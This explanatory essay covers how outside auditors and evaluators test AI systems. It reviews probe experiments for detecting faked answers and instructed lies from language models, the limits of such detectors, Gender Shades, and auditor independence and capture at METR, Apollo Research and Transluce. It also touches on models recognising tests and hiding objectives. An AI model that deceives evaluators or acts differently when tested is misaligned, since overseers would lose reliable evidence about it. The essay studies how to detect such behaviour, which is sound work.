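The weak point in Cen and Alur's case is their claim that black-box results are guaranteed to reflect how an AI system would behave in practice. This is false if a model recognises the test, which Apollo Research cites as a reason for deeper access, or if the company gives auditors different answers from the ones its customers get. Cen and Alur mention manipulation only briefly, as a subject for future work.

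### Experiments on access

Some of the best evidence comes from experiments that give testers different amounts of access to the same model. In 2025 Samuel Marks and colleagues published an auditing game in which teams searched a language model for a hidden objective. *Audits Need Access, Data, and Compute. But How Much?* (Goyal, Cen and Ho, 2026) reports that a team with the model's weights and training data found the objective, while the team that could only send queries did not. This result supports giving testers inside access, but it does not show whether the weights or the data made the difference. If the training data revealed the objective, reading it might have been enough. Goyal and colleagues also cite a comparison in which white-box detectors of deception performed only slightly better than black-box ones.

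Their own study, published in November 2026 and co-written by the same Sarah Cen, used a small neural network, called a probe, as the auditor. The researchers trained the probe to do one audit task and varied how much of the target model it could access, how many queries or transcripts it had, and how large it was, as a measure of computing power. With the least access, the probe received only the model's answer. With more, it also received the numerical score behind the answer, or the probabilities of the words in it. After that came the activations of the model's hidden layers, which are the stages of calculation between input and output, starting with the layer nearest the output.

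The first task was to estimate a fairness gap, the difference between a classifier's average predictions for two groups. Goyal and colleagues scored the estimates by the average size of their error, on a scale where a gap of 0.10 means 10 percentage points.

The other two tasks, detecting faked answers and detecting lies, were both scored by AUROC. For lies, this is the chance that the probe rates a randomly chosen lie as more suspicious than a randomly chosen honest answer. Suppose a probe gives three lies suspicion scores of 0.9, 0.7 and 0.4, and two honest answers scores of 0.5 and 0.2. The lie has the higher score in five of the six possible pairs of a lie and an honest answer, so the AUROC is 5/6, or about 0.83. Guessing would score 0.5 on average, and a perfect detector would score 1.

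| Task | More inside access | More queries or transcripts | A larger probe |
|---|---|---|---|
| Estimating a fairness gap | Cut the error by 0.01–0.03 | Cut the error by 0.04–0.10 with all but the smaller probes | Cut the error by 0.02–0.10 |
| Detecting faked answers | Raised AUROC from about 0.50, by 0.08 with the score and by 0.06 and 0.05 with the last and first hidden layers | Helped up to about 100 queries per model | Rarely helped |
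| Detecting familiar lies | Raised AUROC by 0.13 with the hidden layer nearest the output, and by at most 0.01 with each further layer | Raised AUROC by about 0.17 without hidden layers and 0.06 with them | Raised AUROC by at most 0.035 with 3,000 transcripts |

**Fairness gaps.** Goyal and colleagues trained 1,650 small classifiers on synthetic data to have a wide range of fairness gaps. Inside access added little because a fairness gap is a difference between averages of the outputs, so the outputs already contain what the auditor needs. Suppose an auditor sends n queries, half for each group, to a classifier that returns yes for about half of each. If she simply compares the two averages, her estimate of the gap has a standard error of 1/√n, which is 0.5 with four queries and 0.1 with 100. Seeing the hidden layers would not change that error. For the same reason, ProPublica could measure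 the gap in COMPAS's error rates from thousands of scores without seeing the formula.

**Faked answers.** The developer sometimes reported the model's response to a different input from the one the auditor had sent. To make this hard to spot, the researchers chose a similar input on which the model was about equally confident but gave the opposite answer. A probe that saw only the yes or no did no better than chance, however many queries it had, because the answer alone doesn't show which input produced it. The first hidden layer probably helped because it is closest to the input and retains traces of it.

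Inside access was therefore decisive, but it did not solve the problem. Adding up the average gains gives an AUROC of only about 0.69, although the best combinations of resources did better. The simulated developer also didn't try to forge activations that matched the auditor's query, as a determined developer might. An auditor with a copy of the weights could also catch such a trick by rerunning the query and comparing the answers, provided the copy matched the deployed model. For a public product, testing without permission can substitute for inside access, because auditors could send the same queries from ordinary accounts and the company would not know whom to deceive.

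The third study, on lies, used four language models with 24 to 72 billion parameters, from the Mistral, Gemma, Llama and Qwen families. A user asked whether a statement was true, and hidden instructions told the model either to be honest or to deceive. A reply counted as a lie if the model had been told to deceive and gave a wrong answer about a statement it otherwise got right. The probe had access to the question and the reply but not the instructions.

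Probes given 100 transcripts and one hidden layer reached an average AUROC of 0.92, slightly better than the 0.90 they reached with 3,000 transcripts and no hidden layers. With 3,000 transcripts and one hidden layer, they reached 0.98. But the benefit of access varied by model. Probes using only the text scored 0.91 on Gemma and 0.78 on Mistral, and full access raised those scores by 0.08 and 0.21, so an access rule calibrated on Gemma would be too weak for Mistral.

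These figures probably understate what a black-box auditor could do. The text-only probe received little more than a tally of the words in the question and reply. A human auditor could look up whether the statement was true, or ask the model about it again in another conversation.

Goyal and colleagues then tested the probes on kinds of lies they had not been trained on, such as a model pretending not to know something because the user had announced a harmful purpose. With full access and the most data, average AUROC fell from 0.99 to 0.67. When models lied by choosing a different answer from the one they gave in neutral conditions, detection fell roughly to chance, at 0.49 for Llama and 0.47 for Mistral. On these lies, probes with access to hidden layers did slightly worse than those with access only to word probabilities, and adding training transcripts often lowered performance too. The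 researchers suggest that the probes had partly learned to recognise a model following an instruction to lie. Frontier evaluators worry most about models that deceive people without such an instruction, and high scores on familiar lies are weak evidence that the probes would detect them.

The study has other limits. The classifiers in the first two tasks had only five input features each, far fewer than a real hiring tool might use. Many of the comparisons use the best of 64 runs on the test data, but a real auditor would not know which of her attempts was the best. The study also gave auditors no access beyond activations. It did not let them fine-tune a model, read its training data or choose each query based on the last answer, so it leaves much of Casper and colleagues' case untested. None of the three tasks involved a dangerous ability, such as helping someone make a virus.

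### Matching the access to the claim

The evidence so far suggests that each group's usual approach suits the question it asks. Fairness researchers and many auditors want to know how a system's outputs differ between groups of people, so thousands of queries or records are more useful to them than access to its activations. Frontier evaluators want to know whether a model or its developer is concealing something, and outputs alone can be nearly useless for this if the model or developer has falsified them.

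Neither habit works as a general rule. An auditor who suspects a company of giving her special answers gains nothing by sending more queries through the same channel. A frontier evaluator who can read every layer of a model may still miss a lie unlike those in her training data. Even working inside the company, which most auditors will never get to do, does not guarantee query access, the minimum that Cen and Alur consider necessary. According to Goyal and colleagues, when METR investigated the Hugging Face incident, three researchers spent six days at OpenAI's offices but could not query the main model involved.

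Goyal and colleagues propose that auditors and companies negotiate access, data and computing power together. A company that refuses to reveal its model's activations could offer more queries instead. That could be a good exchange for a bias audit, but an auditor investigating whether the company's answers are genuine should turn it down.

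## Who chooses the evaluator and who controls what is published

When testers need money or access from a company, that company gains some influence over who does the testing and what the public reads. Algorithmic auditors built their reputation on work that gave companies no such influence. Their best-known audit is one of the few whose effects anyone has tried to measure.

### Naming the company

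In *Gender Shades* (2018), Joy Buolamwini and Timnit Gebru tested software that guesses a person's gender from a photograph. Existing test sets contained mostly light-skinned faces, so a good overall score could hide poor results for people with darker skin. Buolamwini and Gebru assembled 1,270 photographs of members of parliament from Rwanda, Senegal, South Africa, Finland, Iceland and Sweden. They labelled each face by gender and by skin type, using a six-point scale from dermatology, and ran the photographs through commercial products from Microsoft, IBM and Face++, a Chinese service. The companies had not hired them or helped design the test.

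The products misclassified between 21% and 35% of the darker-skinned women, but fewer than 1% of the lighter-skinned men. A buyer who saw only the overall accuracy, which ranged from 88% to 94%, might have found it acceptable.

Buolamwini and Gebru sent the companies their results before publication, as security researchers do when they find a flaw in software, and then named them publicly. To see what had changed, Deborah Raji and Buolamwini ran the same photographs through newer versions of the companies' systems in August 2018 for *Actionable Auditing* (2019). They also added two companies, Amazon and Kairos.

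| Company | Errors on darker-skinned women, 2017 | Errors on darker-skinned women, 2018 | Errors on all faces, 2018 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Microsoft | 20.8% | 1.5% | 0.5% |
| Face++ | 34.5% | 4.1% | 1.6% |
| IBM | 34.7% | 17.0% | 4.4% |
| Kairos | not tested | 22.5% | 6.6% |
| Amazon | not tested | 31.4% | 8.7% |

All three companies named in the first audit released new versions within seven months, and all three improved most on darker-skinned women. Of the roughly 270 darker-skinned women in the test set, IBM's old version misclassified about 94 and its new version 46, while Microsoft's errors fell from 56 to 4. Amazon, which the first audit had not named, misclassified about as many of these women in 2018 as IBM and Face++ each had the year before.

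This is good evidence that public naming works, but weaker than the table makes it look. Raji and Buolamwini had no 2017 figures for Amazon and Kairos, so they could not tell whether those companies had also improved. The gap between IBM and Kairos is only 5.5 percentage points, and the margin of error would be about 7 points if the two results came from separate samples of this size. The companies also knew by then what kind of photographs the auditors would use, so they could have improved more on those than on their customers' photographs.

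IBM's case also shows why it matters who does the second test. On a similar set of photographs it had collected itself, the company had reported an error rate of 3.5% for darker-skinned women, about a fifth of the rate the outsiders found. It had counted only answers above a high confidence threshold, which may explain much of the difference. A customer who read only IBM's figure would have thought the problem was nearly solved.

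Amazon disputed the audit. It argued that guessing a person's gender is a different task from recognising a face, and that the researchers had not used the latest version of its software. It kept selling face recognition to police until June 2020, when it announced a one-year pause during nationwide protests over police violence. The protests may have influenced that decision more than the audit did, so it is hard to tell how much being named in an audit changes what a company does when it disputes the findings.

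### Who picks the auditor and who pays

Many auditors do not work this way, because somebody has to pay them. For *Who Audits the Auditors?* (2022), Sasha Costanza-Chock, Raji and Buolamwini catalogued 438 people and 189 organisations involved in algorithmic audits or closely related work, received 152 answers to an anonymous survey and interviewed ten leaders in the field. They concluded that claims to have passed an audit are hard to verify, since there are few agreed standards, and may make harm worse by hiding it.

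Their recommendations included compulsory independent audits against clear standards, compulsory disclosure of the main findings, and a role for the people a system is most likely to harm. They also wanted a formal way to evaluate and perhaps accredit auditors. Auditors would gain business from compulsory audits, so their support for them is weak evidence that they would work. Their support for disclosure is more persuasive, because disclosure would expose their own work to criticism.

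The hiring-technology company HireVue shows what can happen without compulsory disclosure. In January 2021 it announced the results of an audit it had commissioned from ORCAA, Cathy O'Neil's firm, and quoted the auditors as finding that its assessments worked as advertised with regard to fairness and bias. It also announced that it had stopped analysing applicants' faces. Alex Engler, then a fellow at the Brookings Institution, read the audit and objected that it did not support such a broad conclusion. The audit covered one use of the product, a ready-made assessment for people early in their careers. It did not examine the face analysis or the predictions of job performance that had made HireVue controversial.

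Engler's complaint was mainly about HireVue's use of the audit. An auditor can answer a narrow question honestly and still have her name used to support a much broader claim, because the client writes the press release. This is less of a risk for an outsider who chooses her own question and publishes her own report.

In *Outsider Oversight* (2022), Raji and three colleagues looked for remedies in fields with a longer history of auditing, such as finance, health and environmental protection. They argued that calling for more audits would achieve little unless somebody also designed the institutions around them, including rules for who selects the auditor, who pays and what happens after a bad result. If the company selects and pays the auditor, an auditor who reports too many problems may lose the next contract.

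The best evidence on this point comes from the Indian state of Gujarat, where companies had to hire outside auditors to measure their factories' pollution. Esther Duflo, Michael Greenstone and colleagues reported in 2013 on a two-year experiment with 473 plants. Some plants kept hiring their own auditors. For the others, the researchers assigned auditors at random, paid them a fixed fee from a central fund and sent a second team to repeat some of the measurements. In the second year, the researchers also paid these auditors more for accurate readings.

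Under the old arrangement, auditors tended to report emissions just below the legal limit when the true figure was higher. Auditors in the new arrangement were 80% less likely to pass a plant falsely, and the plants they audited then polluted less. The experiment changed several things together, so its results don't separate the effect of the central fund from that of the repeat measurements. Nobody has run a similar experiment for AI, and it is easier to recheck a pollution reading than a judgement about whether a model might deceive its developer. Still, many of the auditors in Gujarat reported falsely while the plants were paying them, even though they were certified and had a legal duty to report accurately.

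### Access by agreement

Frontier evaluators can rarely work as freely as outsiders, because the models that worry them most are often not publicly available. They get access through agreements with developers, which usually cover publication too.

The terms of evaluations have varied considerably, even for one evaluator and one company. When METR (2026) assessed Claude Mythos 5.1 before its release, it had Anthropic's scores on 212 benchmarks and ten working days with the model. METR drafted a summary, Anthropic could review and edit the text, and METR approved the final version. A few months earlier, the four companies that took part in METR's report on rogue deployments had no right to approve the published text. METR called this a meaningful improvement on earlier arrangements, in which it had to submit some reports for approval. A reader who knows only that METR evaluated a model cannot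 tell how much control the company had over the published text.

In September 2026, after the Hugging Face incident, Dario Amodei committed Anthropic to giving outside evaluators "ongoing, employee-like access" and compared them to the supervisors that regulators place inside banks. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, made a similar promise on 12 September. That month both companies also signed the White House Accord, which includes a pledge to work with outside auditors or evaluators.

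Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced on 15 October that a team from METR had started work. The company argued that it cannot publish everything relevant to safety because some of it would help malicious people or competitors, so it would let evaluators see the evidence and publish their reasoned conclusions. It wanted evaluators who had expertise in frontier models and held no shares in the company. It was also working with SecureBio and the consulting firm Accenture, but it gives evaluators other than METR less access and narrower rights to publish. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026) reported that the METR team had company equipment and a workspace. Anthropic cannot veto METR's findings, as Boero (2026) emphasised in *Six évaluateurs indépendants s'installent chez Anthropic*, but it can require some redactions.

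OpenAI took longer and divided the work among more organisations. OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments*, dated 16 November 2026, named Apollo Research, METR, Transluce and Goodfire, a company that studies the internal workings of models. Three of the arrangements for which the parties have published detailed terms compare as follows:

| | Anthropic and METR | OpenAI and Apollo Research | OpenAI and Transluce |
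|---|---|---|---|
| People | Six | Six | Staff whom OpenAI has approved |
| Length | Ongoing, by Amodei's pledge | Four months | Six weeks from early December |
| Access | Described as employee-like | Selected models, training data, test results and monitoring records | A handful of models, selected alignment tests and transcripts |
| Company's power over the report | No veto; can require some redactions | Can request redactions of confidential information, but not merely because a finding is unfavourable | Can request redactions; bars results on internal-only models |

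According to Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI*, OpenAI must approve each Transluce employee before the pilot starts, and can screen them for security, confidentiality and conflicts of interest. A company has good reason to vet people who will work near its most valuable secrets, but the same power would let it reject a known critic, and the public might never find out.

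The two companies' promises differ most from OpenAI's programme on contact with employees. Apollo Research may talk to employees whom OpenAI has approved in advance. If anyone else approaches Apollo's staff, the staff must involve OpenAI before discussing anything substantive, as NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) reported. Sydney Von Arx, who founded the safety research group Nightingale, told NPR that only two of the four organisations seemed able to talk to employees, and that none could read the company's internal Slack messages. She said employees help evaluators find their blind spots. OpenAI replied that assessors can ask to speak to other employees, that no standards for such work exist yet, and that it expects to deepen the relationships over time.

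A further condition is that Apollo Research could publish what an OpenAI employee told it only if OpenAI formally confirmed it or the evaluators established it independently. If an engineer mentioned that a monitoring system had been switched off for a week, for example, Apollo Research would need OpenAI's confirmation or separate evidence, such as the system's own logs. If OpenAI declined to confirm, Apollo Research could disclose the refusal and explain how it limits the conclusions. The rule protects OpenAI from office rumour, but it also makes it harder for evaluators to use what employees tell them candidly.

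Transluce accepts no money from OpenAI for its pilot, though OpenAI pays for computing and supplies devices and desks. METR's assessment of Claude Mythos 5.1 was also unpaid. But METR discloses that the companies it works with have given it access and tokens (the units in which they charge for using a model), which it uses for research and engineering as well as evaluations. Free tokens are worth money to an organisation that runs large experiments, though they are a smaller inducement than a fee.

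Transluce has editorial control of its report, but the agreement prevents it from publishing results about models that OpenAI uses only internally, at least one of which it will examine. The main argument for letting evaluators inside is that some dangers arise long before release, so the public report will omit some of what outsiders most need an insider to tell them. The complete findings will go to the Safety and Security Committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board, which also hears disputes over access and redactions. The committee has some authority over the company but belongs to the same organisation.

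OpenAI's other two arrangements are with METR and Goodfire. METR will look for misbehaviour in the company's largest run so far of reinforcement learning, the stage of training in which a model learns from rewards. OpenAI chose the run, but METR sets its own priorities within it. Goodfire will publish some findings, but its main readers will be OpenAI's own researchers. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, thought Goodfire's arrangement sounded much like contract work. He also cited a report that OpenAI had considered buying Goodfire for more than $5 billion, and that Goodfire declined because it thought it could do more good on its own. The refusal suggests some independence, but a financial auditor would be uncomfortable auditing a company that had tried to buy it.

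Mowshowitz welcomed the choice of organisations and pointed out that nobody had forced OpenAI to run the programme, but he concluded that it fell short of Altman's promise. Transluce agrees on the facts, writing that its access is not comparable to an employee's.

OpenAI had also published principles for outside assessors in September, summarised in Constantin (2026), *OpenAI sets out what safety assessors should test*. One principle gives the company time to fix problems before publication. Buolamwini and Gebru also gave companies notice, but they decided for themselves how long to wait. An embedded evaluator has agreed to the company's rules before finding anything.

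### Six days at OpenAI

METR's inquiry into the Hugging Face incident tested these arrangements before the embedded programmes existed. In the summer of 2026, its three investigators spent six days at OpenAI's offices working on seven questions they had agreed with the company.

An agreed list of questions helps both sides. The company knows what will be investigated, and three people with six days cannot investigate everything. But the inquiry may miss whatever the list leaves out. If investigators come across something odd on the third day, they cannot simply follow it as a journalist would, unless it falls under one of the questions or the company agrees to add another.

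In September, Ajeya Cotra, who worked on the inquiry, argued in *Evidence about risk should be transparent* (2026) that nobody yet has settled methods for measuring the risk of losing control of AI, and that companies rarely make claims precise enough to verify. She therefore wanted third parties to act more like scientists, who publish as much of their evidence as they can, than like inspectors with a checklist.

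She gave three reasons. Companies learn about each other's safety work mainly from publications, because sharing details privately with a competitor is legally and socially awkward. Scientists outside the industry, who would suffer from a catastrophe and gain little from faster progress, cannot contribute to standards if they never see the evidence. Readers also need the evidence to judge the evaluators, because it is hard to tell a tough investigation from a friendly one when the evaluator reports only a verdict.

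Cotra thought the Hugging Face report came fairly close to this ideal, though she was judging her own team's work. The report described its methods but not the investigators' prompts or code, and she told careful readers that "your interpretation of what it means is about as good as mine". Readers can at least test that claim against the report, which they could not do if it gave only a verdict.

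### Eleven weeks at Anthropic

METR's next large investigation was much harder for readers to check. Its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), published on 5 November, examined whether AI was speeding up Anthropic's own research. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), the equivalent of about two and a half full-time staff worked on it from 12 August to 29 October and held about fifteen interviews. That is roughly 140 working days of effort, compared with 18 for the inquiry at OpenAI. METR took no payment but accepted free tokens, which it used mostly to analyse data.

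METR's evaluators saw benchmark scores for unreleased models, internal measurements from training, and figures on staff and computing power. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) recounts that Anthropic could refuse individual requests but gave METR more access than it had expected. METR neither asked for nor received permission to try the unreleased models itself, so its employee-like access did not include testing everything an employee could use.

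Most of the team concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models at well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025. They would not have been surprised if the true figure were 1.3 times or three times. They guessed, with substantial uncertainty, that AI accounted for about 80% of the acceleration.

Anthropic had the right to redact any information that was not already public, and it removed most of the evidence that METR had found most informative. The company said it wanted to withhold confidential information that could help other developers move faster. METR had the right to disclose that material had been redacted and whether its findings depended on that material. It included a table of the important evidence that it could and could not discuss. Some redactions were hard to describe without revealing what they covered.

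Readers may have lost less information about the overall rate than the headline suggests, because METR could publish its analysis of a composite score that combines many benchmarks. That score had risen about 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before. Other reasonable analyses gave figures from 1.1 to 2.9, and METR got 1.4 when it included models from all developers. A sceptic who ignores METR's private evidence is therefore left with a range not very different from METR's own.

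The missing evidence is a more serious problem for the claim that AI caused most of the acceleration. The company could have sped up for other reasons, such as hiring, which one researcher said was probably the biggest factor. The public version omits some of the evidence METR used to choose between such explanations. It does include informal Slack polls in which staff voted with emoji. On average, they thought the best internal model made them about 12 times faster at their own work, but METR treated this as very loose evidence. METR acknowledged that readers had to rely on its judgement "much more than would be ideal".

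Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder who oversees its scaling policy, accepted that the redactions made the work harder to check, but defended them because the details could show other laboratories how to go faster. This reason is plausible, and it applies most strongly when the question is whether research has accelerated. A trick that doubles the speed of research is valuable to a rival and also strong evidence of acceleration, so even a company that redacts in good faith will tend to remove the best evidence. An audit like *Gender Shades* has less of this problem, since a competitor can learn very little about building a better product from a table of error rates by skin type.

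METR has accepted some redactions. In October 2025 it compared the redacted and unredacted versions of an Anthropic report on sabotage and found the redactions justified on balance (METR 2025). The following spring it read the full version of the company's sabotage report on Claude Opus 4.6 and assessed the redactions against four criteria, including their scope (METR 2026). These reviews are useful because the public cannot judge whether a deletion was reasonable, but readers must then trust the evaluator about both the evidence and the deletions.

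### The charge of capture

Economists say that an industry has captured a regulator when the regulator comes to serve the industry it is supposed to control. The legal scholar Lilian Edwards and the mathematician Maurice Chiodo have warned that this could happen to AI evaluators, as has the law professor Evelyn Aswad in Just Security, an online journal of law and policy. Capture doesn't require bribery, since an evaluator who depends on a company for access, meets its staff socially and expects to return next year may come to share its point of view without noticing.

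Gyges (2026) made the bluntest version of this criticism in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*, written just after Amodei's September pledge. The essay answers "No", arguing that METR is not independent enough, has too few staff, and has no power over Anthropic that Anthropic cannot revoke. On independence, Gyges quotes METR's own disclosure that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies and that it works from a shared research centre where some of those employees also have desks. By comparison, an accountant who had lived with or dated the people she was auditing would normally have to withdraw.

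The comparison with banks is also weaker than Amodei implied, because METR works at Anthropic by the company's invitation, while a bank examiner works for a government and the bank cannot make the examiner leave.

The most specific evidence for the charge comes from METR's May 2026 report on rogue deployments. Any participating company could have withdrawn silently before approving the use of its private information. If one had left after an alarming result, readers would have had no reason to suspect it had ever taken part. METR also marked redactions only where it judged them highly relevant to its conclusions about risk, so the report omits some interesting supporting details without a note.

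METR then described how its need for good working relationships had affected its judgement. It had set "a relatively high bar" for the redactions it would contest. It had sometimes left out unflattering claims that were neither solidly defensible nor particularly relevant to the main assessment. It had also tried not to invite comparisons between companies. An auditor in the tradition of *Gender Shades* would find this last choice the strangest, since that paper put pressure on companies by publishing their results side by side.

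METR stood by its conclusions, and each choice is defensible on its own, since careful authors often cut claims they cannot fully support. But the cuts all favoured the companies. An evaluator with no relationship to protect would sometimes, for the same reasons, cut a claim that flattered a company, and METR described no pressure to do so.

Defenders of the arrangement can point out that its terms have improved. A company in the May pilot could leave silently. Anthropic has now announced its arrangement and given up any veto, so a sudden end to METR's work there would be easy to notice. Evaluators also increasingly insist on the right to describe what a company withheld. Apollo Research calls this "meta-transparency" and considers it essential to its pilot with OpenAI. Transluce will report which access requests OpenAI refused and how the refusals affected its conclusions, and it will record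 its working conditions using a standard from the AI Evaluator Forum.

METR's record of criticism is the better defence. In May 2026 METR (2026) reviewed Anthropic's argument that there was very little risk of a catastrophe from Claude Opus 4.6 automating research. It objected to the small sample and the wording of a staff survey the company relied on, and found that the company had counted a missing answer as a "no". METR wrote that it would probably have disagreed with the conclusion on that evidence alone. It accepted the conclusion only because of other evidence that had appeared since the model's release, including its own tests. Anthropic planned to revise the report, and METR published its reviews of both the original and the expected revision, so the mistake stayed on record.

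METR disagreed with Anthropic again in November. Anthropic's public report in August had described the speed-up from AI as significant but short of a doubling. Brinsa reports that the private version was less certain and allowed that the company might plausibly have passed that point. METR calculated from the private figures that one leading indicator implied a factor of 1.97, and suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative than "less than two". In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that the catastrophic risk from the company's July models was low, but thought those models might already have crossed the early warning threshold. Five days later, Anthropic told investors that it had met its threshold for AI that doubles the pace of progress. Whether METR's review influenced that decision is unknown. An outsider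 with only a public account could not have discovered the difference between the two versions of the August report, however independent she was.

METR's disagreements with Anthropic are evidence that it does not merely repeat what its hosts want to hear, but they leave two doubts. First, METR criticised the company's reasoning in both reviews but agreed that the immediate danger was low, so neither disagreement gave Anthropic a reason to stop a release. A harder test would come if an evaluator inside a company judged a model too dangerous to use while the company wanted to go ahead. Second, readers cannot tell how many criticisms an evaluator decided not to make unless it admits to them, as METR did in May.

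Refusing payment does not fully answer the charge either. In Gujarat an auditor who reported too much pollution risked losing a fee, while an unpaid evaluator who reports too much risks losing access, and without it she can publish only what an ordinary customer could find. Even if a foundation or a government paid for every evaluation, the company would still control that access. Taking the choice of evaluator away from the company would help more, but only if the company also had to admit whoever was chosen. Random assignment would change little at present because so few organisations can do the work; METR, for example, is already working with both Anthropic and OpenAI.

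Irene Solaiman, who heads policy at Hugging Face, said of the October announcement that an evaluator's expertise and repeatable tests matter as well as access, EconoTimes reported. Repeatable tests would reduce the need to trust the evaluator's character, because a second team could catch mistakes or leniency. *Gender Shades* was repeatable, and Raji and Buolamwini repeated it within about a year and a half. A second team would need Anthropic's permission to see the evidence before it could repeat METR's work there.

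## What each group asked for in public consultations

Governments put the same questions to everyone in a public consultation and usually publish the answers, so readers can compare what auditors, fairness researchers and frontier evaluators want on subjects none of them chose. Between 2023 and 2025, two American agencies and the European Commission held consultations that drew replies from people in or close to all three groups.

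The replies are advocacy. A company, for example, has reason to recommend rules it already follows. Writing comments also takes staff. According to *Managing Misuse Risk for Dual-Use Foundation Models*, by Schuett, Williams and colleagues, GovAI, an Oxford non-profit that studies the governance of advanced AI, answered the first consultation and then commented on three documents from another agency in 2024. A small community group could hardly comment that often, so its silence would not mean that it had no opinion.

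### The American inquiry into AI accountability

In April 2023, the National Telecommunications and Information Administration (NTIA), an agency of the US Department of Commerce, asked 34 questions to find out how outsiders could get reliable evidence that AI systems are "legal, effective, ethical, safe, and otherwise trustworthy" (NTIA 2023). This wording was broad enough to cover almost any concern. The agency received more than 1,440 comments. According to NTIA's *Artificial Intelligence Accountability Policy* (2024), about 1,250 came from individuals and 175 from institutions. Industry wrote roughly 84 of the institutional comments, advocacy groups 65, and universities and other research bodies 26.

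Nearly half of the individuals who commented were alarmed that companies were training AI on copyrighted work without permission, which is not the main subject of any of the three groups. The institutional comments therefore represent organised opinion better than public opinion. Much of what follows comes from the agency's own account, *Artificial Intelligence Accountability Policy Report* (Goodman, 2024). Its principal author, Ellen Goodman, had already co-written an article that coined the term "audit-washing" for the use of weak audits to mislead.

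Anthropic's *AI Accountability Policy Comment* (2023) asked the government to fund tests for critical risks such as deception and autonomy, for example whether a model could upload itself to the internet and earn money. It also discussed bias, describing a social bias benchmark that took about two and a half person-years to build and a toxicity detector that wrongly flagged African American speech. But it used these examples mainly to show how hard evaluation is, and its proposed threshold for stopping a release depended on dangerous capabilities.

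The Center for Democracy and Technology (CDT), a civil liberties organisation, was concerned about who would define bias. A technical standard for bias audits might have to state how much a system's performance may vary by race or gender, which CDT pointed out is a value judgement. Hugging Face, which has a commercial interest in the rules for AI models, complained that even tests for discrimination tend to be too abstract to prevent harm in real use. Many fairness researchers would call this a problem of construct validity.

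The Alignment Research Center (ARC), whose evaluation team later became METR, and CDT used similar words to ask for different things. ARC wrote that it was "insufficient" to test a system only under the terms of its intended deployment, and wanted evaluators to find out what the model could do with fine-tuning and extra tools. CDT wrote that audits before deployment were "not sufficient", and wanted evaluators to watch what happened once people were using the system. Goodman cites both in support of holding companies accountable throughout a system's life.

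ARC asked for enough access to imitate a criminal who had stolen the model. Anthropic, whose models ARC had been testing since November 2022, agreed that an ordinary customer's access was too weak for testing highly capable models. It was building an interface that would let ARC fine-tune a model without holding its weights. Anthropic wanted to restrict detailed access to "select, highly-vetted auditors" because regular outside access to the weights would make them impossible to secure.

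The AI Policy and Governance Working Group's *Recommendations to the US Department of Commerce (NTIA)* (2023) called for giving access to qualified researchers and auditors who met certain conditions. GovAI proposed several tiers of access, depending on how far the company could trust the researcher. Mozilla's Open Source Audit Tooling project, which supports auditors, asked for tools that outsiders could use to collect data themselves, without companies having to provide it.

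**Independence.** CDT warned that companies might avoid hiring rigorous auditors if they could find superficial ones. Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology wanted "revolving door" rules to keep auditors from working in the industry for several years. Anthropic instead suggested that companies and auditors temporarily exchange employees, because it had found, working with ARC, that outside auditors still relied heavily on the company's own staff. It acknowledged that exchanges would create conflicts of interest. Six METR staff began work inside Anthropic in October 2026, which suggests that the company meant at least part of this proposal. Under both arrangements, though, Anthropic could choose its partner.

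The groups agreed more on making outside tests compulsory. The union federation AFL-CIO wanted mandatory audits, and the research institute Data & Society wanted a mandatory accountability framework. GovAI's *Response to the NTIA AI Accountability Policy Request for Comment* concentrated on foundation models, the general-purpose models on which other products run. According to Goodman, GovAI wanted the law to require third-party audits of these models before and after deployment. Anthropic supported compulsory external red teaming before the release of advanced systems. General business associations, such as the US Chamber of Commerce and the Business Roundtable, were the most opposed and preferred voluntary measures. OpenAI took a position in between, favouring voluntary commitments on testing before release but supporting licences for future models likely to be more capable than any already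 shown to be safe.

Respondents split differently over licensing. The Center for AI Safety, a non-profit concerned with catastrophic risk, wanted powerful systems certified before release for information security, safety culture and technical safety. Engine, which speaks for start-ups, objected that mandatory licences would create a "regulatory moat" around large companies. Its members would have faced that barrier, so the objection was self-interested, but OpenAI also had an interest, as one of the few companies that could easily afford a licence. Goodman wrote that supporters usually wanted licences to address "alleged catastrophic risks", but she did not use "alleged" or a similar word for discrimination.

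**Publication.** Anthropic thought companies should have to disclose how they test their models and what they find, but not publicly if that would expose confidential information. ARC thought that a laboratory that tested its own models because it could not safely admit outsiders should state publicly which dangerous capabilities it was looking for, how, and what it would do if it found them. The AI Policy and Governance Working Group suggested a government register where the public could get audit reports. BSA, a software trade association, argued that companies forced to publish their internal assessments would examine themselves less thoroughly, which may be true but is as much a reason for outside tests as for secrecy.

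Auditors and academics agreed most clearly on legal protection for testers. The Mozilla project asked for protection against retaliation for auditors who publish unfavourable results. Researchers at Boston University and the University of Chicago wanted a law to protect people who study algorithms, and the working group supported "narrowly-scoped" protection for good-faith tests. None of the five submissions Goodman cites on this point came from a frontier developer, but she presents them as examples, so this doesn't show that developers were opposed.

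NTIA, which could only make recommendations, advised federal agencies to require independent evaluations of high-risk systems and classes of models "as needed". It said this requirement might have to be delayed because there were too few auditors and standards. It also recommended federal support for evaluators, guidelines for audits, and national registers of high-risk uses, incidents and "disclosable" audits. It asked only for further study of licensing and of legal protection for researchers.

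The agency defined high risk as risk to "rights or safety". Both a hiring tool and a model that helps with weapons could qualify, so the agency did not have to choose between the groups. Everyone could support the recommendation without agreeing on which to test first if money ran short. The recommendation is much like the law Miranda Bogen imagined, which pleases both sides because each reads it differently.

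### A consultation limited to misuse

The National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) asked a narrower question in July 2024, when its AI Safety Institute published draft guidance (AI 800-1) on how developers of powerful general-purpose models can prevent misuse. The Center for AI Policy's *CAIP Comment on Managing Misuse Risk for Dual-Use Foundation Models* (2024) describes the guidance as voluntary practices against deliberate harm to individuals, public safety and national security. This focus on deliberate harm excludes most of the cases that algorithmic auditors investigate. Idaho officials, for example, applied the state's benefits formula as intended rather than misusing it.

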